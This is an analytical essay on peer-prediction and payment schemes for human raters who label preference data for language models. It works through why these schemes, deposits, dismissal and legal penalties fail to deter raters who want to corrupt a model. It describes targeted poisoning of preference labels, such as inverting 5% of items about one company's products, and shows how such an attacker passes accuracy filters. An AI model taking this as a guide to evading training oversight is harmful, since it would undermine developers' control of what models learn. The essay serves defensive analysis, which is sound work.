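# Why payment and peer-prediction schemes fail against raters who want to corrupt a model

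## How raters train a model and how payment schemes score their reports

Peer prediction is a family of schemes for paying people whose judgements nobody can check. A company shows the same item to several people, asks each for an opinion, and pays each according to how well that opinion predicts what the others report. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) developed the idea for product reviews, refereeing and online reputation systems. It has since been used in artificial intelligence, where companies train language models (the systems behind chatbots) partly on the judgements of raters. A rater is anyone, paid or unpaid, who reads a model's answers and says which are better.

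The theory of these schemes deals with raters who want money. Under the right scoring, these raters earn the most by telling the truth, as long as the others do too. But a rater may also gain from a model that has learned something false or harmful. One view is that no payment can deter such a rater, and another is that a large enough reward can. A compromise is to pay the raters who care about money and limit the damage the rest can do. The choice between these views depends on how easily raters can collude, how many false labels it takes to corrupt a model, and what bad raters want.

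### From a rater's label to a model's behaviour

A rater usually sees a question and two of the model's answers, and marks the better one. This mark is called a preference label. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that companies ask for comparisons rather than grades because people can't attach a meaningful number to a paragraph but can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better.

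A second model, the reward model, learns from these labels to give every answer a numerical score r. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

and training looks for the scores that make the collected labels most probable. If 80 raters out of 100 prefer answer A, the best-fitting gap r(A) − r(B) is ln(80/20), or about 1.39. If 20 of those 80 reverse their labels, the gap shrinks to ln(60/40), about 0.41, and if 40 of them do, the reward model scores B above A. (A real reward model is a neural network that carries lessons from one pair of answers to others, so the effect of a false label is harder to trace than this.)

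The reward model then replaces the raters. The main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the main model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the main model near its starting point, because otherwise it drifts towards degenerate answers that score well. The reward model stays fixed throughout this stage, so any error that raters have put into it affects the main model until training ends.

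Rawat calls this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the predominant method for aligning large language models. A variant called direct preference optimisation trains the main model on the labels without building a separate reward model, and it is just as exposed to false labels. In other variants, an AI system produces the labels, sometimes from a short list of written principles. The concern is then about the people who wrote the principles and trained that system, rather than the raters.

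### Labels without an answer key

A program can check some answers by running code or comparing a sum with the correct result. But most comparisons that go to human raters, such as which of two explanations is clearer, have no answer key. Miller and colleagues list several reasons an independent check may be unavailable, which also apply to rating work: there may be no fact of the matter, only the person who gave the opinion may be able to observe the fact, or the fact may come out too late to base payment on it, as with advice about a long investment. Checking is also expensive, because a company that had experts verify every label would be paying to have the raters' work done again at a higher wage.

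The simplest payment scheme is flat pay, a fixed sum per label regardless of which label the rater gives. In *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment schemes, Lehmann (2024) points out that flat pay gives raters no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. If reading the two answers carefully takes effort, a rater who cares only about income has a reason to skip it.

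The other common check is to include test questions whose answers the company already knows, and to reward or dismiss raters based on the results. This has a large theoretical advantage. As Lehmann notes, if there is any chance that the company will check a report against the truth and pay by a suitable score, raters do best by reporting truthfully whatever the other raters do. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, dismiss random checking because doing enough of it to create proper incentives would waste a lot of effort. They leave out the formal argument, and judging by the numbers below, this objection appears to be only partly right.

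### Honest, self-interested and corrupting raters

How much the payment scheme matters depends on who is rating. An honest rater reads the answers and reports what they seem to show, whatever the pay rule. Dasgupta and Ghosh give teaching assistants and workers with long records of accurate judgements as examples of people a company might trust to do this.

Nearly all the theory assumes a self-interested rater, who wants the most pay for the least effort and does not care what the model learns. In Lehmann's statement of the problem, the person reporting gains only from the pay and does not care what the buyer does with the information.

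A corrupting rater gains when the model learns something false or harmful. This gain is an outside incentive, meaning anything a rater gets from the outcome of the rating other than what the payment scheme provides. It could be money from a third party or political satisfaction. Rawat mentions inattentive, strategic and ideologically motivated labelers together as reasons to think about incentives before training the reward model, but they pose different problems. The payment schemes were built to address inattention. Lehmann says that raters with a stake in the outcome call for different mechanisms, and points to a separate branch of economics that studies advisers who care about the decision their advice will influence.

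### Paying for a match

One small example will serve for comparing the schemes. A rater sees two answers, one on the left and one on the right. Each is equally likely to be the better one (a company can bring this about by shuffling the order). Each rater who reads the pair sees the better answer as better with probability 0.8 and gets it the wrong way round with probability 0.2, independently of the other raters. Two raters who both report truthfully then agree with probability

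0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Output agreement, the simplest way to use this correlation, pays a rater when their report matches another rater's report on the same item. Lehmann traces it to a 2004 computer game by von Ahn and Dabbish, in which two strangers described the same picture and scored when their words matched. The game produced image labels cheaply, as intended.

At 10 cents a match, a truthful rater with a truthful peer expects 6.8 cents per label. A rater who reads the answers and then reports the opposite matches 32% of the time and expects 3.2 cents. The scheme deters lying only through the stake, which is the expected pay a rater loses on one label by reporting falsely instead of truthfully. Here the stake is 3.6 cents.

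Test questions can produce the same stake. Suppose that one item in twenty is a test and that raters cannot tell which. A correct test answer must then earn $1.20, since 0.05 × 120 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 3.6 cents per label. A truthful rater earns 4.8 cents a label on average, which is less than under output agreement. So, at least for checks of this kind, the waste that Dasgupta and Ghosh complain of comes from the expert labour of making enough reliable test items and from keeping them hidden, not from the pay.

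Output agreement works in the example because neither answer is the favourite before anyone reads them. Suppose instead that raters mark single answers as good or bad, that 90% of answers are good, and that raters are still right 80% of the time. A rater looks at an answer and sees "bad". Since bad answers are rare, the likeliest explanation is that the answer is good and the rater has misjudged it:

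P(good | saw "bad") = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 = 0.692.

A truthful peer will therefore say "good" with probability 0.692 × 0.8 + 0.308 × 0.2 = 0.615. Honestly reporting "bad" earns 3.8 cents on average, while reporting "good" earns 6.2. The scheme thus pays this rater more to hide the rare bad answers, which are the ones the company most needs to find.

The imbalance can also come from the raters. In an example from Miller and colleagues, half of all products are good, and 85% of buyers are pleased with a good product and 45% with a poor one. A disappointed buyer then expects the next buyer to be pleased with probability 0.54, so a reward for matching the next buyer's report would lead the disappointed buyer to report being pleased. Raters who are easily impressed by fluent prose would produce the same pattern.

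Output agreement also discourages raters from using their expertise. In Lehmann's example, a player sees a picture of an Iberian lynx and recognises the species. If the player doubts that the partner will recognise it too, it is better to type "lynx". Similarly, a rater who spots an error that most people would miss loses money by pointing it out.

### Scoring a forecast instead of a match

Miller and colleagues repair the skewed case by changing what the company scores. A report of "bad" is evidence about what the next rater will say, even when "good" remains the better bet. The company can turn each report into a forecast of a peer's report and pay for the quality of the forecast. It goes like this:

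1. The company works out beforehand how common good and bad answers are and how often raters see each kind correctly. Past ratings can supply the estimates.
2. Each rater reports what he or she saw, without knowing what the others have said.
3. For each rater the company picks another rater as the reference.
4. From the first rater's report it computes, by Bayes' rule, the probability of each report the reference rater might make.
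5. It compares that forecast with what the reference rater did report, and pays according to a strictly proper scoring rule, which is a formula under which a forecaster's expected score is highest for the forecast that he or she believes, and lower for every other.
6. It multiplies the scores by a constant large enough to repay the effort of reading, and can add a fixed sum so that nobody ends up owing money.

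The rater does no arithmetic. It is enough to trust that the company's calculation is sound.

One proper rule is the quadratic score. If the forecast gives probability g(n) to report n, and the reference rater reports n, the score is

$$2g(n) - \sum_h g(h)^2$$

In the running example, a report of "left" becomes the forecast "left 0.68, right 0.32". The squares of these probabilities add up to 0.565, so a match scores 2 × 0.68 − 0.565 = 0.795 and a mismatch scores 2 × 0.32 − 0.565 = 0.075. A rater who saw "left" and reports it expects a score of 0.68 × 0.795 + 0.32 × 0.075 = 0.565. If the rater reports "right" instead, the chance of a match falls to 0.32 and the expected score falls to 0.306.

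The gap between these two numbers is the loss a rater expects when they believe the forecast p and the company scores the forecast q. It equals the sum of the squared differences between p and q, here 2 × (0.68 − 0.32)² = 0.259. This stake, in units of the score, depends on how far a rater's own impression shifts the prediction about the next rater.

When the two answers are equally common, the method adds nothing to output agreement, because the score is a fixed sum plus a bonus for matching. The two schemes differ when one answer is more common. The method then turns a report of "bad" into the forecast "good 0.615, bad 0.385" and a report of "good" into "good 0.784, bad 0.216". A rater who saw "bad" expects 0.527 for reporting it and 0.470 for saying "good". Honesty still pays more, but the margin is 0.057, compared with 0.259 when the answers are equally common. The company can restore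 the larger margin by multiplying the payments by about four and a half, but only if it knows the margin has shrunk.

The scheme's weak point is that the company must know the prior and the raters' accuracy, and the raters must share its view of both. Lehmann thinks these conditions are unlikely to hold in most real applications. A rater with extra private information, such as the likely reference rater's tastes, may see that the company's forecast will be wrong and adjust the report to correct it. Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters state such beliefs separately, which makes the form longer.

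According to the summary in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), the two known ways to do without the prior are to ask the raters for it or to compare their reports across many items. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each rater for an answer and a forecast of how the others will answer. According to Lehmann, the common prior follows from these reports. Truthful reporting is also an equilibrium under this scheme, but the original version needs a very large pool of raters on each item, and a rating company typically buys only a few labels per pair.

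### The trouble with always saying "left"

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single rater can gain by deviating alone. Truth-telling is an equilibrium in the method just described, but there can be others. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) lists four pure strategies for a rater with two possible reports: tell the truth, report the opposite, always give the first answer, or always give the second, the last two regardless of what the rater observes.

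Suppose every rater always says "left". Their reports always match, so under output agreement each rater earns 10 cents every time, compared with 6.8 cents under truthful reporting. A rater who says "right" instead earns nothing, so "always left" is an equilibrium, and it lets raters skip the reading. It is called uninformative because the reports do not depend on what the raters saw. The quadratic score has the same problem, since each rater scores 0.795 when everyone says "left", compared with 0.565 under truthful reporting.

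This is hard to avoid when raters are scored on one item at a time. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) reports an earlier result by Jurca and Faltings for two raters, one item and two possible reports. Any scheme that asks only for the reports and makes truthful reporting an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. For larger groups, Kong and colleagues show that a company can in general make truthful reporting the best-paid equilibrium by choosing the scoring rule carefully and modifying the payments slightly. Their result relies on one report being more common than the other. When left and right are equally likely, a group that inverts every report only swaps the two names, so no calculation on the reports can distinguish it from a truthful group.

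### Paying only for agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh use several items at once. Two raters who always say "left" agree on the item they share, but each one's report also agrees with the other's reports on completely different items, where agreement cannot reflect anything they saw. So the scheme pays for agreement on the shared item and deducts the agreement that the two raters' habits would have produced anyway:

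reward = (agreement on the shared item) − (agreement between reports on unrelated items).

Shnayder and colleagues give the simplest version, which uses both raters' reports on one item, only the first rater's report on a second item, and only the second rater's report on a third. The first rater earns a point if the two reports on the shared item match, and loses a point if his report on the second item matches the other rater's report on the third.

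In the running example, two truthful raters agree on the shared item with probability 0.68 and on unrelated items with probability 0.5, so the expected reward under Dasgupta and Ghosh's definition is 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18. (The closed formula in their proof drops a factor of two and would give 0.09.) A rater who always says "left" gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 against a truthful peer, and if every rater says "left", each gets 1 − 1 = 0. A rater who inverts their reports gets 0.32 − 0.5 = −0.18 against a truthful peer.

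| What the rater does | What the peer does | Output agreement (cents) | Quadratic score | Multi-task reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the truth | Tells the truth | 6.8 | 0.565 | 0.18 |
| Always says "left" | Tells the truth | 5.0 | 0.435 | 0 |
| Inverts | Tells the truth | 3.2 | 0.306 | −0.18 |
| Always says "left" | Always says "left" | 10.0 | 0.795 | 0 |
| Inverts | Inverts | 6.8 | 0.565 | 0.18 |

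At 10 cents a point, reversing a label costs a rater 3.6 cents under the multi-task scheme, the same as under output agreement. The deduction removes only the profit raters could make by all giving the same answer without reading. Under either scheme, reading the answers and reporting truthfully earns a rater only 1.8 cents more than always saying "left", so if reading takes more than 1.8 cents' worth of the rater's time, the company has to pay more per point. Dasgupta and Ghosh include a scaling factor in the reward for this purpose. The rewards can be negative, but adding one point to every payment prevents this without changing the differences between payments.

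The deduction also handles the skewed case without an estimate of the prior, because a popular answer matches unrelated reports more often too. Consider again the rater who saw "bad" when 90% of answers are good. A false "good" matches a truthful peer on that item with probability 0.615. But each report also counts once in the deduction for some other item, where "good" matches an unrelated report with probability 0.74, the overall rate of "good" reports. On average, the lie is therefore worth 0.615 − 0.74 = −0.125, while an honest "bad" is worth 0.385 − 0.26 = +0.125.

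For this to work, every report must count towards the deductions as often as it counts towards the agreements. Raters must also be unable to pick out items on which their peers will be worse than usual. The original scheme handles only two possible reports. Shnayder and colleagues extend it to longer scales, such as marks out of five, by rewarding any pair of reports that occur together more often than they would by chance, so a rater who reports a 5 can be rewarded when a peer reports a 4.

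### What the theorems promise

Miller and colleagues prove that payments exist under which truthful reporting is a strict equilibrium, meaning that if everyone else tells the truth, each rater expects to earn less by doing anything else. The result requires that the company know the prior and the pattern of errors, and that different impressions lead to different forecasts of the peer's report. It does not guarantee that truth is the best-paid equilibrium, and in the running example it isn't.

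Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that reading carefully and reporting truthfully is an equilibrium under their scheme if every rater is right more than half the time and the company assigns items and peers suitably. If, in addition, raters treat all items alike, no other equilibrium pays more. In one other equilibrium, which pays the same, everybody reads carefully and then reports the opposite of what they believe. The paper calls this unnatural, risky and unlikely to arise, which seems fair for raters who want only money, since they would gain nothing by arranging it. Dasgupta and Ghosh also show that if there is any chance that a rater's peer always reports truthfully and is right more than half the time, answering without looking is no longer an equilibrium, even if the company does not know who the honest raters are.

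These statements all concern a single rater deviating alone. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that raters cannot collude because they do not know who their peers are, but groups that do coordinate can often defeat the scoring. Knowing an equilibrium is also not enough to predict which strategy the other raters will choose. Lehmann contrasts this with checking reports against a known answer, where telling the truth is best whatever others do, and advises against peer schemes wherever such checking is possible.

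Experiments give the theory only modest support. In a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues (discussed by Lehmann and by Kong and colleagues), online workers played a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds with the payoffs visible. They soon settled on untruthful reports that paid better, and a comparison group on flat pay told the truth more often. The set-up favoured flat pay, though. Telling the truth took no effort, since workers only had to pass on a signal they had received, and nobody had told them that truth was an equilibrium. A company buying labels that take real reading could not count on the same honesty for a flat fee. The experiment does show that ordinary workers can find the profitable equilibria without training in game theory, at least when the game is small and they play it repeatedly.

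The proofs also depend on assumptions about what raters want. Miller and colleagues assume risk-neutral raters who maximise expected wealth, and show how to adjust the payments for people who dislike risk. Shnayder and colleagues state the shared assumption most plainly: a rater's utility rises in proportion to the payment, and the reports affect it in no other way. None of these theorems covers a rater who wants to corrupt the model, because that rater also cares what the reports do to the model.

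## The case that payment cannot deter a rater who wants the model corrupted

A rater who cares what the model learns weighs the pay lost by labelling falsely against a better chance of getting the model they want. Suppose that a corrupted model is worth V to the rater, in money or its equivalent. The rater gives k false labels, each at the cost of the stake s, and together these labels raise the probability of corruption by d. If the rater maximises expected gain, as the payment theorems assume, the scheme deters the attack only if

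$$k \times s \ge V \times d$$

In the running example the stake is 3.6 cents per label, so 500 false labels cost the rater $18. If those labels raise the chance of corruption by one percentage point, the scheme deters anyone who values the corruption at $1,800 or less. If they raise it by ten points, the limit falls to $180. The rater also chooses k, the number of false labels, so the inequality has to hold for every k.

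The company sets only s. On the pessimistic view, it cannot observe V or d, and s has an upper limit, so it can never be confident that the inequality holds.

### What the company cannot see and cannot raise

Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024), in *STAKESURE*, apply the same kind of inequality to blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many independent computers, called validators, keep in agreement. They count a blockchain as safe if corrupting it would cost an attacker more than the attacker could gain. In June 2023 the Ethereum blockchain carried about $410 billion of assets, while its validators had put down only $33 billion in deposits. Deb and colleagues argue that this was less alarming than it looks, because an attacker could steal only through certain kinds of transaction. Similarly, V is the rater's gain from corrupting the model, which could be very small even if the company loses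 a fortune.

Nobody can put an upper limit on the political satisfaction a rater might get from corrupting a model, or on what a hostile government might pay for it, and the rater has no reason to reveal the figure. A blockchain analyst, by contrast, can put an upper limit on a theft by looking for the transactions that would let the thief take money out.

V can also arise without malice, because a partisan rater may sincerely think that steering the model improves it. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that raters may have reasons to steer a model once they understand how the company combines their labels. When raters disagree, the standard way of fitting a reward model works much like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their average position. Raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule. An and Du describe it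 as an open problem to design pay, sampling and aggregation together so that raters cannot steer models towards harmful or partisan behaviour.

The effect on the model, d, need not grow in proportion to k. If 80 of 100 raters prefer answer A, B takes the lead only once 31 of their labels are reversed. Those 31 false labels cost at most $1.12 in total lost pay. A rater who knows that 30 others have already lied can put B ahead for 3.6 cents or less, while a rater who expects everyone else to be honest gains nothing by lying about this pair. The same payment can therefore deter a corrupting rater who expects to act alone but fail to deter one who expects allies.

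The stake has a ceiling because of limited liability, the condition that raters can lose the pay on offer but cannot be made to pay anything in. Let w be the expected pay for an honest label. A false label can't earn less than nothing, so if the company pays for each label separately,

$$s \le w$$

Under output agreement, w is 6.8 cents. Without a larger payroll, a better scoring formula could raise the stake from 3.6 cents to at most 6.8. Even if the company cancelled all of a rater's pay on discovering one false label, a rater hired for 10,000 labels would lose at most $680. No scoring rule on that budget can deter a rater for whom V × d exceeds $680. The company could raise the pay, and some proposals scale payments to the outside incentive, but it would then need some idea of how large that incentive is.

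Some raters have no pay to lose. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes training models on the preferences of ordinary, unvetted users, whereas earlier work typically assumed contracted professionals. If the users are unpaid, the stake is zero, so the inequality fails for every user who has something to gain and some chance of affecting the model.

### Adversaries without a price

Computer security can avoid these unknowns by using what Deb and colleagues call the Byzantine model, in which up to a fixed share of the participants may do anything and the rest follow the rules. The analyst proves that the system works as long as that share stays below some threshold, such as a third. The proof does not include V. The adversary has no preferences that a payment could appeal to, so there is no deterrence condition to satisfy, and protection has to come from keeping the adversaries few or making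 the system tolerate them.

*Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds* (Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang, 2021) brought this kind of adversary into peer prediction. Its adversarial raters look at the items, pool what they have seen and submit whatever reports they like, as if one person controlled them all. Schoenebeck and colleagues describe such raters as "unlikely to respond to monetary incentives" and say that earlier payment schemes offer no guarantees when they are present. The paper's mechanism is for crowds that include both adversarial and self-interested raters, and its truthfulness guarantee covers only the self-interested raters' pay. Schoenebeck and colleagues leave the detection and punishment of adversaries to future work.

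Other papers exclude corrupting raters by assumption. In *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge*, Radanovic and Faltings (2018) assume that each rater either maximises expected pay or, with some small probability, reports a random value, and they say they "do not consider adversarial agents". Random raters do less damage than corrupting ones. If a fifth of the raters in the running example answer at random, the share of reports favouring the better answer falls from 80% to 74%, and it stays above half even if nearly all raters answer at random. If a fifth invert their reports instead, the share falls to 68%, and if more than half do, the worse answer gets the majority.

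More general theories of what raters want still don't cover a rater who wants to corrupt the model. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* drops the usual assumption that a rater's satisfaction rises in proportion to pay, because real bonus rules and people's preferences are often non-linear. But it still assumes that the rater cares only about the score. *Users as Annotators* describes the whole field of annotation mechanism design as a framework for giving incentives to self-interested agents.

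These statements limit what the theorems cover, but they are not evidence that corrupting raters ignore money. Schoenebeck and colleagues offer the remark about monetary incentives as a reason for their model without measuring whether it is true, and there could well be a rater who would take $50 to drop the attack. Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, also criticises the security model when anyone can join a system anonymously. A proof that the system survives as long as fewer than half its participants are hostile gives little assurance unless it is expensive to control half of them. He thinks the designers of Bitcoin, whose security rests on such a proof, should have treated security as a question of incentives from the start. A rating platform with open sign-up has the same problem. A pessimist would therefore do better to argue that the company cannot tell which corrupting raters have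 a price, or what it is, than to argue that none of them has one.

### Lying about one item in twenty

An attacker who lied on every item would at least be conspicuous and badly paid. But suppose a rater wants the model to recommend one company's products, and that questions on which this could matter make up 5% of the items. The rater reads everything carefully, reports truthfully on the other 95%, and inverts the 5%. The chance of matching an honest peer is then

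0.95 × 0.68 + 0.05 × 0.32 = 0.662,

compared with 0.68 for an honest rater. Output agreement pays this attacker 97.4% of the honest wage.

The multi-task scheme of Dasgupta and Ghosh deducts the agreement expected by chance. A truthful report earns 0.18 points on average and an inverted one loses 0.18, so an attacker who inverts 5% of labels averages 0.95 × 0.18 − 0.05 × 0.18 = 0.162, a loss of 10%. This percentage is higher than under the previous scheme mostly because the deduction shrinks the honest wage, which makes the same loss a larger share of it. If the company adds one point to every payment so that none is negative, the loss falls to about 1.5%. The table gives the results for 10,000 labels, 500 of them false, at 10 cents a point.

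| Scheme | Honest rater earns | Attacker earns | Attacker loses | Loss as share of honest pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output agreement | $680 | $662 | $18 | 2.6% |
| Multi-task reward | $180 | $162 | $18 | 10% |
| Multi-task reward plus one point | $1,180 | $1,162 | $18 | 1.5% |

The attack costs $18 under each scheme, and the company goes on paying the attacker a nearly full wage while it happens.

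The attacker's overall score looks like that of a slightly less accurate honest rater. The attacker picks the better answer 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2), so they have the same match rate as an honest rater who is right 77% of the time. It takes about 2,700 labels for the gap between the attacker's match rate of 66.2% and the other raters' 68% to reach two standard deviations, and by then the company has learned only that this rater is slightly less accurate than the others. The filter in *Users as Annotators* would probably miss this attacker too. It shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and estimates each user's reliability from which answers they prefer. Someone who lies only about one company's products will usually choose the better model's answers.

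Honest work on the other 95% may also be getting easier to fake. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) discusses a finding by Bastani and Cachon that paying for accuracy becomes very expensive as AI suggestions improve, because raters can copy a nearly perfect suggestion without doing the work. An attacker could copy the suggestions everywhere except on the target topic and keep up a good record with little effort.

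Scores for each topic are much more revealing. On the target items, the attacker matches honest peers 32% of the time instead of 68%, and a hundred such items are enough to show the difference. But the company has to examine the right topic, and most of the other raters on it have to be honest. Even then, low agreement doesn't show that anyone lied, since an honest expert may also disagree with peers on one topic and agree on the rest.

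### Deposits

The obvious way to remove limited liability is for the company to ask raters for a deposit and keep some of it when they label falsely. Blockchains do this on a large scale, in a practice called slashing. In the kind of system that Deb and colleagues study, an attack on the ledger's consistency needs validators who hold a third of the deposits, and they can lose that entire third, which is $11 billion if the deposits total $33 billion.

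Slashing works because the offence can be proved. A validator who attacks the ledger typically signs two contradictory messages, and any computer can check the signatures. Deb and colleagues separate such faults from those that people have to argue about, such as censoring transactions, and mainly analyse slashing for the provable kind. A rater who reports that the worse answer is better produces no such contradiction, and an honest rater makes the same report 20% of the time.

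Test questions with known answers can supply some of the missing proof. If one item in twenty is a test and the rater pays a fine F for each wrong answer to a test, inverting a label raises the chance of a wrong answer from 0.2 to 0.8 and so adds 0.05 × 0.6 × F to the expected fine. For a stake of $1 per false label, F has to be about $33. Over 10,000 labels there are 500 tests. The honest rater fails 100 of them and pays about $3,330 in fines, while the targeted attacker fails 115 and pays about $3,830. The attack now costs $500 instead of $18, but the company has to find raters who can put down several thousand dollars, and must raise their basic pay to refund the fines for honest mistakes. An honest validator has no comparable expense, since well-run software doesn't sign contradictory messages by accident.

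The calculation also assumes that 5% of the tests cover the attacker's topic. If the company has no answer key for that topic, none of the tests cover it, and the attacker pays no more in fines than any other rater.

A deposit can be useful even when it is smaller than the attacker's gain. *Adversarial procurement in blockchains* (2026) models a buyer who pays several computers to deliver a mathematical proof while an attacker tries to stop the delivery. In its examples, a deposit worth 5% of the penalty for failure cuts the percentage loss by ten times as much in some conditions as in others. But the buyer sees at once when a proof isn't delivered, while a company that collects preference labels receives the false ones on time with the rest.

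A malicious adversary may also accept the loss and attack anyway, as Deb and colleagues concede. They propose using forfeited deposits to compensate the victims. A company could put the deposits towards retraining a corrupted model, but only after discovering the corruption.

### Dismissal and identity

Dismissal is the more practical threat because it needs no deposit, and a company can stop giving work to a rater on suspicion alone. The rater then loses the advantage of this job over the next best one. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* connects theft by employees to efficiency-wage theory, in which firms get workers to put in effort by paying more than they have to. Suppose a rater earns $20 an hour, could earn $15 elsewhere, and expects another 1,000 hours of work. Dismissal would cost the rater $5,000. If 500 false labels raise the chance of dismissal by ten percentage points,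 the threat adds an expected loss of $500 to the $18 the rater loses through the scoring.

So the threat of dismissal can easily matter more than the payment formula. Budish finds an even bigger jump for blockchains, where an attack costs three or four orders of magnitude more if the attacker stands to lose the full value of their equipment and not just the running cost of the attack. This is a reason to prefer long-term, well-paid raters over people who label a few hundred items for pocket money, quite apart from the quality of their work. However, the threat does not deter a rater who was already going to leave next week.

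The threat of dismissal also works only if false labels make dismissal more likely, and they barely do when raters are judged by their overall match rate. A cut-off strict enough to catch the targeted attacker will also catch honest raters who are 77% accurate. Once those raters know they may lose their jobs anyway, honesty protects them less, which removes part of the deterrent. Screening raters before they start doesn't solve the problem. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest screening to ensure a minimum level of skill, but they credit David Evans of the online-course company Udacity with asking why students who grade carefully on the screening assignments would keep doing so afterwards. A corrupting rater has every reason to pass the screening honestly and begin lying later.

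Verifying a rater's identity does not itself raise the stake, but dismissal means little without it. Schoenebeck and colleagues note that crowd workers are often transient or anonymous. A rater who can open a new account loses only the old account's record. If the company checks documents and allows one account per person, dismissal becomes lasting and a single attacker can supply only one person's share of the labels. Someone could still pay verified raters for the use of their accounts, and checking documents cannot reveal what a rater wants the model to learn.

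### Legal liability

Legal penalties can take more from an attacker than any job paid. Budish compares a bank with a blockchain. A bank robber has to overcome the guards and then the police, and also faces an expected punishment, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. A blockchain that relies only on its own security has the equivalent of guards alone, so the cost of that security has to rise in proportion to what it protects. Courts are cheaper because the same courts deter a great many crimes. A payment per label is like the guards, because the company has to pay it on every item whether or not anyone is attacking.

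By the same reasoning, a 1% chance of a $100,000 judgment adds $1,000 to the expected cost of an attack, more than the rater in the running example could earn from 10,000 labels. In some economic models, the best deterrent is a punishment so severe that nobody has to carry it out. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* notes that governments cannot go that far because fairness and constitutional limits require the punishment to fit the crime.

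The threat of punishment does little to deter a rater because the risk of being caught is low. The company would have to know who the rater is, and the rater would have to live where a court can reach them, which rules out anyone working for an uncooperative government. The company would then probably have to prove that the labels were false and that the rater knew it, which is hard when the comparisons have no answer key. Messages in which raters plan the attack, or a payment from a third party, would be much better evidence than the labels, but a rater acting alone out of conviction leaves neither.

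## The case that a large enough reward can outweigh an interest in the outcome

On a more hopeful view, a large enough payment can outweigh a rater's outside incentive to lie. If a lie is worth $10 to a rater, a scheme that makes the lie cost $11 should prevent it, wherever the $10 comes from. Goel, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2020), in *Peer-Prediction in the Presence of Outcome Dependent Lying Incentives*, work out how large the payments have to be when every rater would gain from the same lie.

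### Outbidding a refund

The main example is a web service whose provider owes its customers a refund when the service is slow. Hiring an independent firm to measure the speed is expensive, so a platform asks the customers. Each of n customers reports "good" or "bad" and receives a refund of R times the share of "bad" reports. Every "bad" report raises the refund, so customers do best by reporting "bad" whatever they saw. If they all do, each collects the full R and the reports contain no information about the speed.

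Goel and colleagues add a side-payment, using a rule from an earlier scheme called the peer truth serum. The platform compares each customer's report with that of another customer of the same service. Let q(y) be the share of all the other reports, across every similar service, that say y. A customer who reports y then receives

$$\alpha\left(\frac{1}{q(y)} - 1\right) \text{ for a match, and } -\alpha \text{ for a mismatch,}$$

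where α is a scale that the platform chooses. A match on a rare report earns more than a match on a common one, so customers gain nothing by picking the popular answer. The platform reads q off the reports and does not need to know the prior. Customers also don't have to rate more than one service, as they would under the multi-task scheme of Dasgupta and Ghosh.

The size of α depends on how well one customer's experience predicts another's. For a customer who saw good service, Goel and colleagues measure this by

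$$\delta = \frac{P(\text{peer saw good} \mid \text{saw good})}{P(\text{peer saw good})} - \frac{P(\text{peer saw bad} \mid \text{saw good})}{P(\text{peer saw bad})}$$

and take the lowest value over all customers. With the numbers from the running example, where both reports are equally common and truthful peers agree 68% of the time, δ = 0.68/0.5 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.72.

A customer who saw good service and reports "bad" gains R/n in refund and expects to lose α × δ in side-payments. Hence their first theorem: truth-telling is a strict equilibrium if

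$$\alpha > \frac{R}{n\delta}$$

Suppose there are 100 customers and R is $1,000. One lie gains the liar $10, so the scale must exceed 10/0.72, or $13.89. At that scale, a truthful customer wins $13.89 with probability 0.68 and loses it with probability 0.32, for an average gain of about $5. The platform pays $500 in side-payments and $50,000 in refunds, because half the reports are "bad". If everyone lies, refunds are $100,000. The side-payments would still total $500 with 1,000 customers, because each lie would move the outcome by a tenth as much.

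Goel and colleagues estimated the scheme's cost using real measurements that 339 trusted agents made of 5,825 web services. They counted a response within one second as good, which made 84% of the responses good, and calculated what a platform would have paid if the agents had been customers with a refund at stake. With about 40 customers per service, the platform saved almost as much as it would have with perfectly honest customers. It still saved a good deal when a tenth of the customers always reported "bad". But the simulation assigned a strategy to every customer, so it measures only the scheme's cost and provides no evidence that real people would tell the truth in return for the side-payments.

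### When everyone expects everyone else to lie

The first theorem doesn't rule out a second equilibrium, in which all 100 customers report "bad". The side-payments are then zero and each customer gets $1,000, compared with about $505 if everyone tells the truth. A customer who expects everyone else to report "bad" has no reason to report anything different.

Goel and colleagues prove that wherever this equilibrium, in which everyone lies, exists, the platform cannot make telling the truth pay better than lying without a loss. In the example, the platform would have to add more than $500 per customer to an average refund of $500. The total would be more than the $1,000 per customer it pays when everyone lies.

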